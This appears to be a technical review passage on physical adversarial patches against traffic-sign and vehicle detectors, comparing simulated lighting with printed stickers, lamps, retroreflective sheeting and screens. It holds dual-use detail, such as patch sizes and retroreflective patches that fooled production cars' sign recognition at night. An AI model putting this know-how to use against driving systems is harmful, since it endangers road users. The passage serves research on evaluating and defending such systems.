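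The R-PGA team also printed and fitted all the rival camouflages, and the quality of such work can vary a lot. DTA scored 80.4 here in normal light but 38.2 at noon in the RAUCA team's test, while ACTIVE scored about 25 in both. The models and cameras differed, but a 42-point gap for one method suggests that at least one DTA print didn't represent the method fairly. Bias against gradient calibration and GRAC seems less likely than usual, because three designers of gradient calibration and four of GRAC also worked on R-PGA. They still had more reason to perfect their newest method than their older ones.

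Nobody reported the gloss of the stickers. A highlight from the lamp and an overexposed white block can look identical in a photograph, so it is unclear from the strong-light scores which one weakened the patterns. Printing each camouflage twice, once with a matt laminate and once with a glossy one, would distinguish the two effects, because overexposure should affect both prints while a sharp highlight should appear mainly on the glossy one.

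## Relighting patches on photographs of real road signs

Road signs are flat, so pasting a patch onto a photograph of one is much easier than repainting a car. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the *REAP* benchmark this way from street photographs, in which only the patch is simulated. A program adjusts the patch to each photograph, estimating the lighting from the sign's pixels.

The benchmark covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street images from around the world. One version, REAP, sorts the signs into 100 common types. A simpler version, REAP-S, has 11 classes based on shape and size, such as octagons and small diamonds. Each of those classes has a standard size, so Hingun and colleagues could specify patches in inches. Their "small" patch, 10 by 10 inches, covers about 9% of a stop sign.

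### From the sign's pixels to the patch

To compute the geometric transform, the program fits an ellipse or a polygon to the sign's outline, finds four reference points and calculates the perspective mapping from a front view of the sign to the photograph. Triangular signs have only three such points, so their patches get a simpler transform without foreshortening.

The relighting transform takes four steps:

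1. Put the red, green and blue values of all the sign's pixels into a single list, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Find the 20th percentile of the list and call it $\beta$.
3. Subtract $\beta$ from the 80th percentile and call the difference $\alpha$.
4. Replace every colour value $P$ in the patch with

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

A clean digital image of a sign uses the whole range from 0 to 1, but a photographed sign nearly always uses less of it, so the formula compresses the patch into the photographed sign's range. Percentiles are safer than the minimum and maximum because a few stray pixels hardly affect them.

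Suppose a stop sign in dull light has pixel values with a 20th percentile of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.55, so $\alpha$ is 0.40 and $\beta$ is 0.15. Relighting changes an orange patch pixel with RGB values of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, a dull brown. It also changes black from 0 to 0.15 and white from 1 to 0.55. Without relighting, the patch would stand out from the sign far more than a real print could.

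The formula works poorly when black lettering covers less than a fifth of a white sign, because both percentiles then fall within the white. They might be 0.70 and 0.74, which would make $\alpha$ only 0.04 and turn the patch an almost uniform pale grey. The benchmark would then understate the attack's strength.

### Checking the colours against real patches

To test the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes with different lighting, each with and without a printed patch. They then digitally inserted the same patch into the photo of the bare sign and compared its pixels with those of the printed patch. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical difference, was 0.110, or about 28 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

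They tried several other relighting methods, and the best had errors of 0.113 to 0.118. The error varied more between photographs than between these methods, so the test gives little reason to prefer the percentile method to the closest alternatives. They chose the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest error on these same 44 pairs. They report no error for a patch without relighting, so it is unclear how much the formula improved the match.

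This test compared pixels, not detector outputs. A detector's output may change sharply with a small colour error or not at all with a large one, which is why the experiments with real lamps in the next section are useful.

### Attack success on real and synthetic signs

Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors trained on traffic signs: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and the transformer-based DINO. They also attacked a copy of each that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on patched images. The attacker knows the detector's inner workings and designs one patch per class of sign. An attack succeeds if the detector misses or misclassifies a sign it had previously found.

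For comparison, they followed a common older method: they rotated a clean synthetic sign by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at a random place in a photograph. They set the detectors' confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the 11 classes. A "large" patch is two 10-by-20-inch rectangles.

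| Detector | Small patch, synthetic | Small patch, real sign | Large patch, synthetic | Large patch, real sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

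Tests on synthetic signs overestimated the attack's success rate for every detector and patch size, including a medium size not shown here. They also ranked the sign classes in the wrong order. Against Faster R-CNN, small patches succeeded on 97.5% of synthetic octagons and 50.8% of synthetic medium rectangles, but on 27.7% of real octagons and 34.0% of real medium rectangles. Subtracting a fixed amount from a synthetic result therefore can't correct it.

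Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than researchers had believed. That holds for small patches, but the large ones fooled all three ordinary detectors on more than 80% of the real signs. The paper's text also says that small patches raised the share of missed signs in REAP-S by 8 to 12 percentage points, but its table shows rises of 23 to 32.

The near-zero rates for the adversarially trained DINO also warrant some caution. In several tests this detector did better with a patch than without, which Hingun and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the training patches. They call for more research before anyone relies on the result, although even patches designed for individual photographs fooled the detector on only 2.7% of signs.

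### With and without relighting

Hingun and colleagues also changed one transform at a time during evaluation. The scores below are mean average precision, which averages over classes and several overlap thresholds. A lower score again means a stronger attack.

| How the patch is inserted | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective and relighting | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Position and scale only, with relighting | 49.9 | 46.0 |
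| Perspective, no relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Without relighting, the scores fell by 14 and 17 points. Hingun and colleagues reported that attack success rose correspondingly, by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. Simplifying the geometry lowered the scores by only 3 points and 1 point, and relighting had a larger effect than geometry in every class of sign.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the simplified geometry still puts the patch in the right place at the right size, while the other test removes relighting altogether. The paper lists the patch's position, along with lighting, among the factors that matter most.

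Lighting also explains only part of the gap between synthetic and real signs. For small patches, that gap was 34 points with Faster R-CNN and 50 with YOLOF, so relighting might account for slightly less than half of it. The rest would come from other differences between photographed signs and clean drawings, such as wear, blur and partial obstruction.

The attack probably weakens because relighting reduces the patch's contrast. Moving the percentiles closer together reduces the contrast further, and it also raised the detectors' scores. YOLOF scored 41.7 with the 5th and 95th percentiles and 50.4 with the 30th and 70th. The size of the effect therefore depends on the percentiles, which Hingun and colleagues chose using 44 pairs of photographs. But every relighting method they tried left the attack at least 8 points weaker than no relighting did, so relighting does seem to weaken the attack.

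Hingun and colleagues varied the patch's colours at random during optimisation, which an attacker might do to prepare for relighting. They tried three strengths of colour change, and none made a clear difference. Faster R-CNN missed between 15.5% and 16.1% of the signs, compared with 15.4% for a patch optimised without colour changes.

### What two numbers per sign can reproduce

On their conference poster, Hingun and colleagues call the relighting a "brightness-contrast" transform, and it handles those two properties well. A darker exposure lowers $\alpha$. Haze, or an even reflection of the sky, lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$.

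REAP cannot reproduce a colour cast, because all three colour channels share one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$. If sunset gave the white lettering on a sign red, green and blue values of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.45, REAP would still render the white parts of a patch as neutral grey. Hingun and colleagues avoided fitting each channel separately because that could completely change the patch's hue. On a stop sign, for instance, the green and blue values are low because the paint is red, and a program that attributed this to the light would tint the patch red. R-PGA had to resolve the same ambiguity between paint and light for cars. The problem is easier to solve for signs, because their colours are standardised and white lettering could serve as a reference for the light.

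The formula also applies the same adjustment across the whole sign. If a tree shades half of it, the percentiles mix sunlit and shaded pixels, and the patch comes out too dark on the sunny side and too bright on the other. The patch also lacks local effects such as a shadow edge crossing it or a highlight on one corner, which can affect a vision model's output. *RFLA* (2023) reports that simulated spots of reflected light on 200 images of stop signs misled one older classifier in 68.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the spots' shape, and another in all of them. A search had placed the spots where they did the most harm, so an accidental highlight would cause fewer errors.

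Each pair of numbers applies to one photograph and can't be used to predict how a glossy sign will look from another position. The formula also assumes that the patch has the same finish as the sign, so a matt patch on a shiny sign would show glare that it wouldn't have in reality.

Generative relighting models could in principle add local shadows and highlights. *WildRelight* (Wang, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such models produce very realistic pictures on synthetic benchmarks but have largely not been verified on real scenes. Replacing REAP's formula with one might make the patches more convincing without making them more accurate.

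### Headlights and retroreflective sheeting

The assumption of a shared finish fails most clearly at night. According to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), traffic signs carry sheeting that redirects headlight beams back towards the vehicle. Glass beads or tiny prisms inside the sheeting produce this effect, called retroreflection. In the rendering equation, the sheeting's BRDF peaks sharply where the outgoing direction points back along the incoming one. The microfacet formula that game engines commonly use peaks near the mirror direction instead, so no roughness or metallic value can make it reproduce a sign's retroreflection.

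The coefficient of retroreflection measures the light a square metre of sheeting sends back for each lux that reaches it, in candelas per lux per square metre. For white-on-red signs, FHWA lists minimum values of 35 for the white parts and 7 for the red. Matt white paper with an albedo of 0.8 has a coefficient of about 0.25 (the albedo divided by $\pi$). Under headlights alone, a sign that just meets the minimums has white lettering about 140 times as bright as the paper and a red background about 27 times as bright.

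A white paper patch on that sign would look almost black, but REAP would render it about as brightly as the lettering because it would take its percentiles from the glowing sign. The error could help or harm the attack, depending on the pattern, so a night-time result for a paper patch would be weak evidence of how a real one performs.

Brightness also depends on the observation angle, which is the angle at the sign between the headlight and the viewer. FHWA's minimum values apply at 0.2 degrees. A camera 0.7 metres above a headlight has this observation angle at 200 metres from the sign and an angle of 1.1 degrees at 35 metres. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that one type of prismatic sheeting loses brightness rather quickly as the angle increases. A lorry's camera, mounted much higher above the headlights, would record a different brightness.

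An attacker can exploit these properties with patches made of retroreflective sheeting. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) matched the patches to the colour of the sign, for example white on white, to make them hard to notice by day. In headlights, the patches change the sign's appearance. The 3D program Blender has no built-in retroreflection, so the researchers photographed four kinds of sheeting and built a model from the measurements. They then used a search to choose the patches' positions and sizes.

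The attack succeeded at least 93.4% of the time in simulation at 35 metres, and at least 60% against the sign recognition of two production cars, a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note. Using a daytime photograph, REAP would render such a patch as a barely visible white rectangle and would not reveal the danger at any time of day.

### Newer models and commercial systems

No later paper appears to have repeated REAP's comparison of real and synthetic signs on newer detectors. The 2025 benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* is broader, with 13 attacks and 11 detectors, but it covers objects in general and doesn't isolate the effect of relighting patches on signs.

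A small experiment from August 2026 shows that printed patches can still fool newer image classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two paper bars stuck on a real 35 mph speed limit sign, covering about 19% of it. Four classifiers, two of them transformers, each classified photographs taken from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. They were correct in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after a new kind of training. The attackers had designed the bars against other models, so a patch designed against these classifiers might have fooled them more often. However, the test used only one sign at very short range and did not require the classifiers to locate it in a street scene.

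Results on cars suggest that a success rate per image is a poor guide to what a driver would experience. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems and found lower success rates overall than expected. It points to a common design that keeps a sign in memory once the system has detected it. To hide a sign from such a system, a patch has to work in frame after frame as the car approaches. If it worked in 80% of frames independently, it would work in ten in a row only 11% of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, Wang and colleagues calculate that ignoring this memory can misstate an attack's success by about 50 percentage points. That is as large as the biggest gap Hingun and colleagues measured between synthetic and real signs for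 small patches on ordinary detectors.

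## The same patch under real lamps and under digital colour changes

REAP compared the colours of digital and printed patches but did not check whether a detector responded to both in the same way. *Breaking the Illusion*, by three researchers at Graz University of Technology, tested this by changing the real light on a printed patch, imitating the change digitally and running a detector on both versions.

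### A tabletop scene with a fixed exposure

The scene consisted of a bottle, a cup, a spoon, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. The Graz team printed two patch designs from earlier papers on ordinary paper. The "global" patch, made to attack YOLOv3, can be placed anywhere in view and is meant to suppress every correct detection. The team scored it by mean average precision over the objects. The "local" patch, made to attack YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it hides, and the team scored it by the detector's confidence in that object.

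The room's lighting ranged from 4 to 61 lux, and an IKEA RGB lamp supplied the colours. A webcam normally adjusts its exposure to compensate for dim or bright light. The team fixed the exposure time, so more light made the picture brighter, up to the point of overexposure.

The printed and digital patches responded similarly to changes in size and angle, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. Changes in brightness and colour affected them very differently.

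### When bright areas clip

Dimming the room hardly weakened the global patch. In bright light, however, the printed patch stopped working once parts of the picture clipped (their pixels reached the maximum value). YOLOv3 then scored as well as it did without a patch. The digital patch remained effective over the whole range.

Too much light does more harm than too little because pixel values are clipped at a maximum. Suppose two neighbouring blocks have pixel values of 0.8 and 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the maximum and values are proportional to light. At a quarter of the light they become 0.2 and 0.125, and their ratio stays the same. At twice the light both reach 1, and the boundary between them disappears. Clipping also changes hues, because each colour channel clips separately. At three times the light, an orange with red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 becomes 1, 1 and 0.3,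 which is yellow.

The local patch didn't follow the same pattern. The table gives YOLOv5's confidence in three of the objects.

| Light | Person | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 25 lux | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Normal light, no patch | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

More light made the patch better at hiding the person and worse at hiding the racket. The team suggests that the local patch had fewer bright spots and so clipped less, but calls for further tests. They did not report confidence scores for the unpatched objects at each light level, so the picture of the person may have become too pale to recognise even without the patch.

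Cameras on cars adjust their exposure, so they are less likely to overexpose a whole scene. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested a printed road patch under 12 light levels in a miniature set-up, using the camera of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The pictures looked similar at all but the two darkest levels. High-dynamic-range imaging, which captures very bright and very dark areas together, also helps. In a test in *SoK* (2024), a laser shining into the camera made a detector miss a stop sign, but the detector found the sign when high-dynamic-range imaging was on.

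Part of a road scene can still clip because exposure depends on the whole picture. In a mostly shaded street, a sunlit white panel may lose all its detail while the road looks normal. Clipping depends on both the light level and the exposure, so the Graz lab's 61 lux, though less than a thousandth of direct sunlight, does not rule it out.

### A coloured lamp and its closest digital match

In the team's main example with the RGB lamp, YOLOv3 had a mean average precision of 0.40 with the printed patch in the scene, compared with 0.14 in the closest digital imitation. The digital test therefore made the patch look much stronger than it was under the lamp.

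To imitate the lamps digitally, the team trained a small neural network on photographs of the scene in different light. The network estimated brightness, contrast, hue and saturation factors from each photograph. Applying these factors to a picture taken in natural light was meant to reproduce the lamp-lit one. The team had only 28 photographs and used 23 for training, four for validation and one for testing.

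The match was poor. The network's mean squared error was 0.53, apparently on pixel values that the team had rescaled to a variance of 1. If so, the four factors left about half of the variation between pixels unexplained. The team concludes that such colour changes do not fully capture the effect of a coloured lamp.

Some of the gap between 0.40 and 0.14 also comes from printing the patch. The digital scene used the original patch file, but the printed patch had paler colours and softer edges when photographed. The team could have removed this difference by photographing the print in white light and recolouring that photograph.

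The team also tested the patches across the range of hues. The printed global patch failed under lamp hues between 200 and 300 degrees, roughly blue to magenta. Shifting the hue digitally caused only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees. The team suspects that YOLO had seen few red or violet scenes in training.

However, the lamp's hue setting doesn't fully describe its light. With the local patch on the bottle, YOLOv5's confidence was 0.35 at a hue of 42 degrees and zero at 43. One degree of hue is unlikely to cause that drop, so the brightness or saturation of the light probably also changed.

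### Why pixel values cannot predict a coloured lamp

A camera's value for colour channel $c$ is

$$P_c = \int E(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $E$ is the lamp's power at wavelength $\lambda$, $\rho$ the share of that wavelength that the ink reflects, and $S_c$ the channel's sensitivity. The lamp's spectrum meets the ink's reflectance separately at every wavelength, and only then does the camera add up the results into three numbers. A digital colour change has to start from those three numbers. The standard method, set out in *RGB Pre-Training Enhanced Unobservable Feature Latent Diffusion Model for Spectral Reconstruction* (2025), divides each channel by the old light's value in that channel and multiplies it by the new light's.

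In a simple example, a camera's red channel averages only two bands, orange and deep red. A white lamp supplies one unit of light in each band, while a red lamp supplies two units of deep red and no orange. White paper has a red value of 1 under both lamps, so the digital method leaves the red channel unchanged.

| | Ink A | Ink B | Ink C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of orange light reflected | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
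| Share of deep red light reflected | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Red value under the white lamp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Red value under the red lamp | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Digital prediction for the red lamp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If inks A and B also have the same green and blue values, they look identical under the white lamp. Under the red lamp, one is four times as bright as the other. No formula applied to the pixel values can predict this difference, because the values are the same for both inks. Inks A and C contrast under the white lamp but not under the red one. A change of lamp could therefore remove contrasts that a patch depends on, or add new ones.

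Colours that match under one light but not another are called metamers. *One-to-Many Spectral Upsampling of Reflectances and Transmittances* (2023) renders a pattern that looks uniformly purple in daylight but becomes visible under a fluorescent lamp. Different inks are more likely to look the same to a camera under narrow-band or strongly coloured light, according to *Off the Planckian Locus* (2025). *Jointly Optimizing Color Rendition and In-Camera Backgrounds* (2022) describes a similar problem in film studios that light actors with RGB LED panels. A colour chart displayed on the panels would look largely correct, but a real chart lit by them shows colour errors.

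CARLA has the same limitation as the digital recolouring, because Unreal Engine normally represents both light and surface colour with three numbers. *Spectral Rendering Without a Spectral Renderer* (2026) presents a method that could remedy this by storing six numbers per colour and running an ordinary renderer twice. The method's average colour error under a fluorescent lamp was about 1.3, on a scale where a difference of 1 is barely visible. To use it for a patch, a researcher would first have to measure the reflectance spectra of the printed inks.

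The error is probably small in daylight, because sunlight contains all visible wavelengths. It matters more at night, under sodium street lamps or next to brake lights and LED signs.

Even so, a rough colour model can be good enough to design a patch. SwitchPatch was optimised using simulated coloured light, and a printed version made a distance-estimation model wrongly place the vehicle carrying it farther away under red light and closer under green.

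### Weather filters over the whole picture

Woo and Lee's aerial study, published in June 2026, used digital filters to simulate weather. They optimised patches to hide cars from a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures. One patch covers part of the roof, another is three strips on the ground around the car, and a third has strips only to the left and right of the car.

In weather training, the program pastes the patch into an aerial photograph, then applies one of seven equally likely options to the whole picture: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. Because the patch and its surroundings change together, a bright patch never appears in an otherwise dark street.

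The filters imitate how weather looks in a picture but don't model how it changes a surface. The rain filter draws grey streaks, blurs the picture and reduces its lightness by 30%, but it doesn't make the patch glossy. The snow filter multiplies the lightness of darker pixels by 2.5 throughout the picture, so black ink turns pale along with the tarmac. The darkening filter multiplies lightness by a random number between 0 and 1, so some training pictures must have been almost black.

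Woo and Lee then tested the patches digitally, with and without the filters. These are the results with the filters on, in per cent.

| Patch | Weather in training | Mean average precision | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 | – |
| Random pattern on roof | – | 16.5 | 34.8 |
| Roof | No | 7.1 | 64.1 |
| Roof | Yes | 6.4 | 54.4 |
| Around the car | No | 9.5 | 78.0 |
| Around the car | Yes | 6.6 | 71.8 |
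| Left and right | No | 13.5 | 62.4 |
| Left and right | Yes | 12.3 | 59.4 |

The weather filters alone lowered the score for unpatched cars from 56.2 to 34.2. Without that baseline, some of the filters' effect would seem to come from the patch.

Woo and Lee conclude that weather training doesn't help, because confidence fell less with it for all three patches, whether or not the test used filters. But weather training did better on mean average precision in all six comparisons. The two measures can disagree because a larger average fall in confidence doesn't necessarily hide more cars. Suppose two cars each start with a confidence of 0.9. One patch lowers them to 0 and 0.5, an average fall of 72%, and another lowers both to 0.4, a fall of 56%. If the detector ignores anything below 0.45, the second patch hides both cars and the first hides only one.

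Du and colleagues had tried the same kind of weather training in 2021, using road-image filters called Automold. In their digital tests, it produced weaker patches by both measures. The digital evidence is therefore mixed and gives no strong reason to expect these filters to help.

It is unknown whether weather training helps printed patches, because Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without weather effects, and Woo and Lee reuse their printed results. These results do show that the ranking of patches in digital tests can change in print. Strips around the car caused the largest fall in detector confidence in both digital studies, but in sunlight the printed strips reduced confidence to 43% of its original level for a grey car and 75% for a white one. Printed roof patches reduced it to 25% and 29%. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch works better because it moves with the car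 and stays in view, while small placement errors can spoil the effect of strips on the ground.

### From a tabletop or a drone to the road

Overhead tests can also fail for reasons that have little to do with light. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, drove a Jeep with printed patches through the Californian desert and filmed it from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although digital patches worked on pictures of the same desert.

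Hartnett and colleagues mainly suspect the change of scale, although the sun was bright enough to cause glare on the Jeep and the wheels threw up dust. In a digital example, resizing either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its original size cancelled the attack. The only patch they had trained to withstand changes of size did no better. We therefore can't tell from their result how much the light contributed.

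A view from above also avoids the grazing reflections that can hide much of a bonnet pattern from an oncoming car. Good results for roof patches in sunlight are therefore weak evidence that a patch would still work under glare on the road.

The Graz scene differed from a street in that the objects stood still, the printed patch was usually parallel to the image plane, and the room had no moving shadows or changing distances. Clipping and metamers can affect any colour camera, so both could weaken a patch on a road. But the scores of 0.40 and 0.14 come from one arrangement of household objects, so they can't serve as a correction factor for driving simulations.

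## Sun glare and a misprinted blue on an altered stop sign

Stickers designed to make a classifier read a stop sign as "Turn Left Ahead" worked in 78 of 140 indoor photographs and in none of 70 outdoor ones. In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) attribute the outdoor failure to sun glare and a blue that looked different in print than in the digital file. Two similar attacks in the paper worked in all of their outdoor photographs.

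### Choosing the area and the colours

GRAPHITE is a method for designing stickers when the attacker sees only the classifier's final answer, without confidence scores or gradients. It looks for the smallest altered area that still works under varied viewing conditions:

$$\min_{\delta,M}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert M\rVert_0 \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\,F(t(x+M\cdot\delta)) = y\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the picture of the stop sign, $M$ marks the altered pixels, $\lVert M\rVert_0$ counts them, and $\delta$ is the colour changes. $F$ is the classifier, and $y$ is the label the attacker wants it to output. Each $t$ is a random change of view and light, and the expectation is the share of these changes under which the attack succeeds. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of keeping the altered area small.

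The method first pastes the target sign over the whole stop sign, then removes small squares of the pasted sign, starting with the least useful. It then adjusts the colours of what remains by trying random changes. An attack takes about 126,000 queries on average because the method estimates each success rate from 100 random transformations.

"Turn Left Ahead" is a white arrow on a blue disc, so this attack started with a lot of blue, some of which remained over the "P" of "STOP". The two successful attacks imitated a 30 km/h speed limit sign and a pedestrian warning sign, which are red, white and black. The failed attack also altered the fewest pixels, 51 of the 1,024 in the classifier's input, compared with 88 for the speed limit and 105 for the pedestrian sign, so an error in one colour may have mattered more.

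### What a gamma curve leaves unchanged

The random transformations rotated the sign by up to 50 degrees, changed its distance and cropping, and blurred the stickers. For lighting, they used gamma correction, which applies one curve to every colour value:

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}}^{\,\gamma}$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. In half the cases $\gamma$ lay between 1 and 3.5, which darkens the picture, and in the other half it lay between 1/3.5 and 1, which brightens it. A value of 0.5 could become anything from 0.09 to 0.82, but 0 and 1 stay the same for any $\gamma$.

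Pure blue has red, green and blue values of 0, 0 and 1, so gamma correction never changes it. Feng and colleagues found many pixels of exactly this colour in the spot over the "P". That blue therefore never appeared paler or darker during optimisation, except where blurring mixed it with neighbouring colours.

Other colours do change, but a single $\gamma$ can't reproduce a reflection or a shifted ink. The table shows three invented examples and the $\gamma$ each channel would need, which is $\ln x_{\text{out}} / \ln x_{\text{in}}$.

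| Change | Before (R, G, B) | After (R, G, B) | $\gamma$ needed (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A highlight adds 0.2 to red paint | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.52, 0.52 |
| A printer dulls a strong blue | 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.86, 0.87, 4.09 |
| A printer dulls pure blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.70 | none works |

In the second example, red and green need to be brightened slightly, while blue needs to be darkened more than GRAPHITE's range allows. The gamma curve also applies to the whole picture, but a highlight may cover only part of the sign, and a printer may misprint only the blue.

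REAP's linear relighting formula would have changed the pure blue. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.15, the blue's RGB values go from (0, 0, 1) to (0.15, 0.15, 0.75). But the formula can't represent one ink printing wrongly while the others print well.

### The field tests

Feng and colleagues put the printed stickers on a real stop sign, 30 inches (76 centimetres) across. They took five photographs from each of 14 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 45 degrees. They did this outdoors, indoors with the lights off and indoors with the lights on. They also filmed each sign from an approaching car and analysed every tenth frame. YOLOv3 detected the sign in most pictures, and a separate classifier, trained mainly on German signs, then classified it.

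The table gives the share of pictures, in per cent, in which the classifier gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Target | Digital test | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 86 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Pedestrians | 79 | 97.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 82.1 |
| Turn Left Ahead | 80 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 0 | 19 |

The digital test did not predict the failure. The pedestrian and "Turn Left Ahead" attacks had almost the same digital score, yet one always worked outdoors and the other never did. The other two attacks did best outdoors, so outdoor light can't be harmful to stickers in general, and something about this pattern made it fail.

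A score of 0% means only that the classifier never labeled the sign "Turn Left Ahead". It may still have given the sign another wrong label.

### Darkening the photographs

To test their explanation, Feng and colleagues edited the photographs they had already taken, without reprinting the stickers or changing the digital design. Darkening the 70 outdoor photographs raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 52.9% (37 photographs). Increasing the contrast and lowering the brightness of the 42 drive-by frames raised the rate from 19% (8 frames) to 47.6% (20 frames). After this edit, the attack worked in all of the last 11 frames, when the car was closest to the sign.

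The paper doesn't state how strong the edits were or how many settings the team tried. If they chose the settings that worked best, the improved rates overstate what a fixed correction would achieve. They describe editing the images, not just the blue spot, so the sign's red and white presumably changed too. Recolouring only the spot would have tested their suspicion about blue more directly.

The edits can't separate glare from printing error. Suppose the blue spot appears in a photograph with red, green and blue values of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.90. The printer may have produced that pale blue, or it may have produced a deeper one (0.15, 0.25, 0.70) and reflected light added 0.2 to each value. Darkening has the same effect in both cases.

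The indoor photographs are more informative because they show the same stickers in different light. A printing error alone can't explain why the success rate fell from 55.7% indoors to zero outdoors, but it could explain why this attack did worse indoors than in the digital test while the other two attacks did better. After darkening, the outdoor photographs came within two successes of each indoor set. This would fit a combination of causes, in which the printing error weakened the attack and outdoor brightness reduced its success rate to zero. However, the close match is weaker evidence because the amount of darkening is unknown.

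"Sun glare" is probably also too narrow a name for the outdoor problem. A smooth, upright sign reflects the sun into a camera only when the sun is in a particular direction. For a camera 10 metres in front of the sign and 0.7 metres below its centre, the sun would have to be behind the camera and only 4 degrees above the horizon. The attack failed at all 14 camera positions, and one sun position couldn't produce such a highlight at every one of them. A broad sheen from a slightly rough sticker, overexposure, or a blue ink that looks different in daylight than under lamps would be more likely to affect all the photographs.

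A black square printed next to the blue one would help to distinguish sun glare from a misprint. Glare would brighten both squares, while an error in the blue ink would leave the black one unchanged. Photographing the stickers indoors beside a colour chart would show any printing error without the glare.

Feng and colleagues recommend better models of lighting and printing for extreme colours. They tried penalising unprintable colours, but this shrank the palette and often made good attacks too hard to find.

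### Screens in noon sun

Screens avoid the limits of ink but are more affected by sunlight. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to the back and side of a car and switched between patches as the camera moved around it. They filmed from 4 metres away over a quarter circle, first in an underground car park and then outdoors on a sunny day at noon. An attack succeeded in a frame if YOLOv2, an older detector, did not detect a car, even if it detected a bus or truck instead.

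They tested three kinds of patch, which lowered different scores inside the detector. The results are success rates in per cent.

| Score that the patch lowers | Car park | Noon sun |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that any object is present | 40 | 15 |
| Score for the class "car" | 41.3 | 21.6 |
| Product of the two | 80 | 23.2 |

Hoory and colleagues report no outdoor result with the screens blank, so the detector might have missed the car in some of these frames even without a patch. They say the sun brightened the surroundings and its reflection in the screens blinded the camera. They had randomly varied brightness, contrast and noise during training, partly to prepare the patches for reflections, but this evidently didn't prepare them for direct sun.

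Reflections can weaken both a print and a screen, but a screen also looks dimmer in bright surroundings because it emits a fixed amount of light. A print reflects a fixed share of the incoming light, so it brightens along with everything around it.

The next table compares the two, in candelas per square metre. It assumes that the screen emits 300 for white and 0.3 for black, and diffusely reflects 1% of the incoming light. It also assumes that the print has an albedo of 0.8 for white and 0.05 for black, with no gloss, and that the light is 75 lux in the car park and 50,000 lux on the upright surface in the sun.

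| | Car park | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Print, bright and dark blocks | 19 and 1.2 | 12,700 and 800 |
| Contrast of the print | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Screen, white and black | 300 and 0.5 | 460 and 160 |
| Contrast of the screen | 560 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |

In the sun, the screen's white is only about 4% as bright as white paint beside it. If the camera sets its exposure so that the paint just reaches the maximum pixel value of 255, the screen's white appears at about 53 and its black at about 29. The detector receives a dark grey rectangle with a faint pattern, and reflections of the sky and street in the glass hide the pattern further.

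A matt surface might be enough to fix glare on a print, but a screen would also need to be much brighter. Hoory and colleagues suggest LED lights as an alternative.

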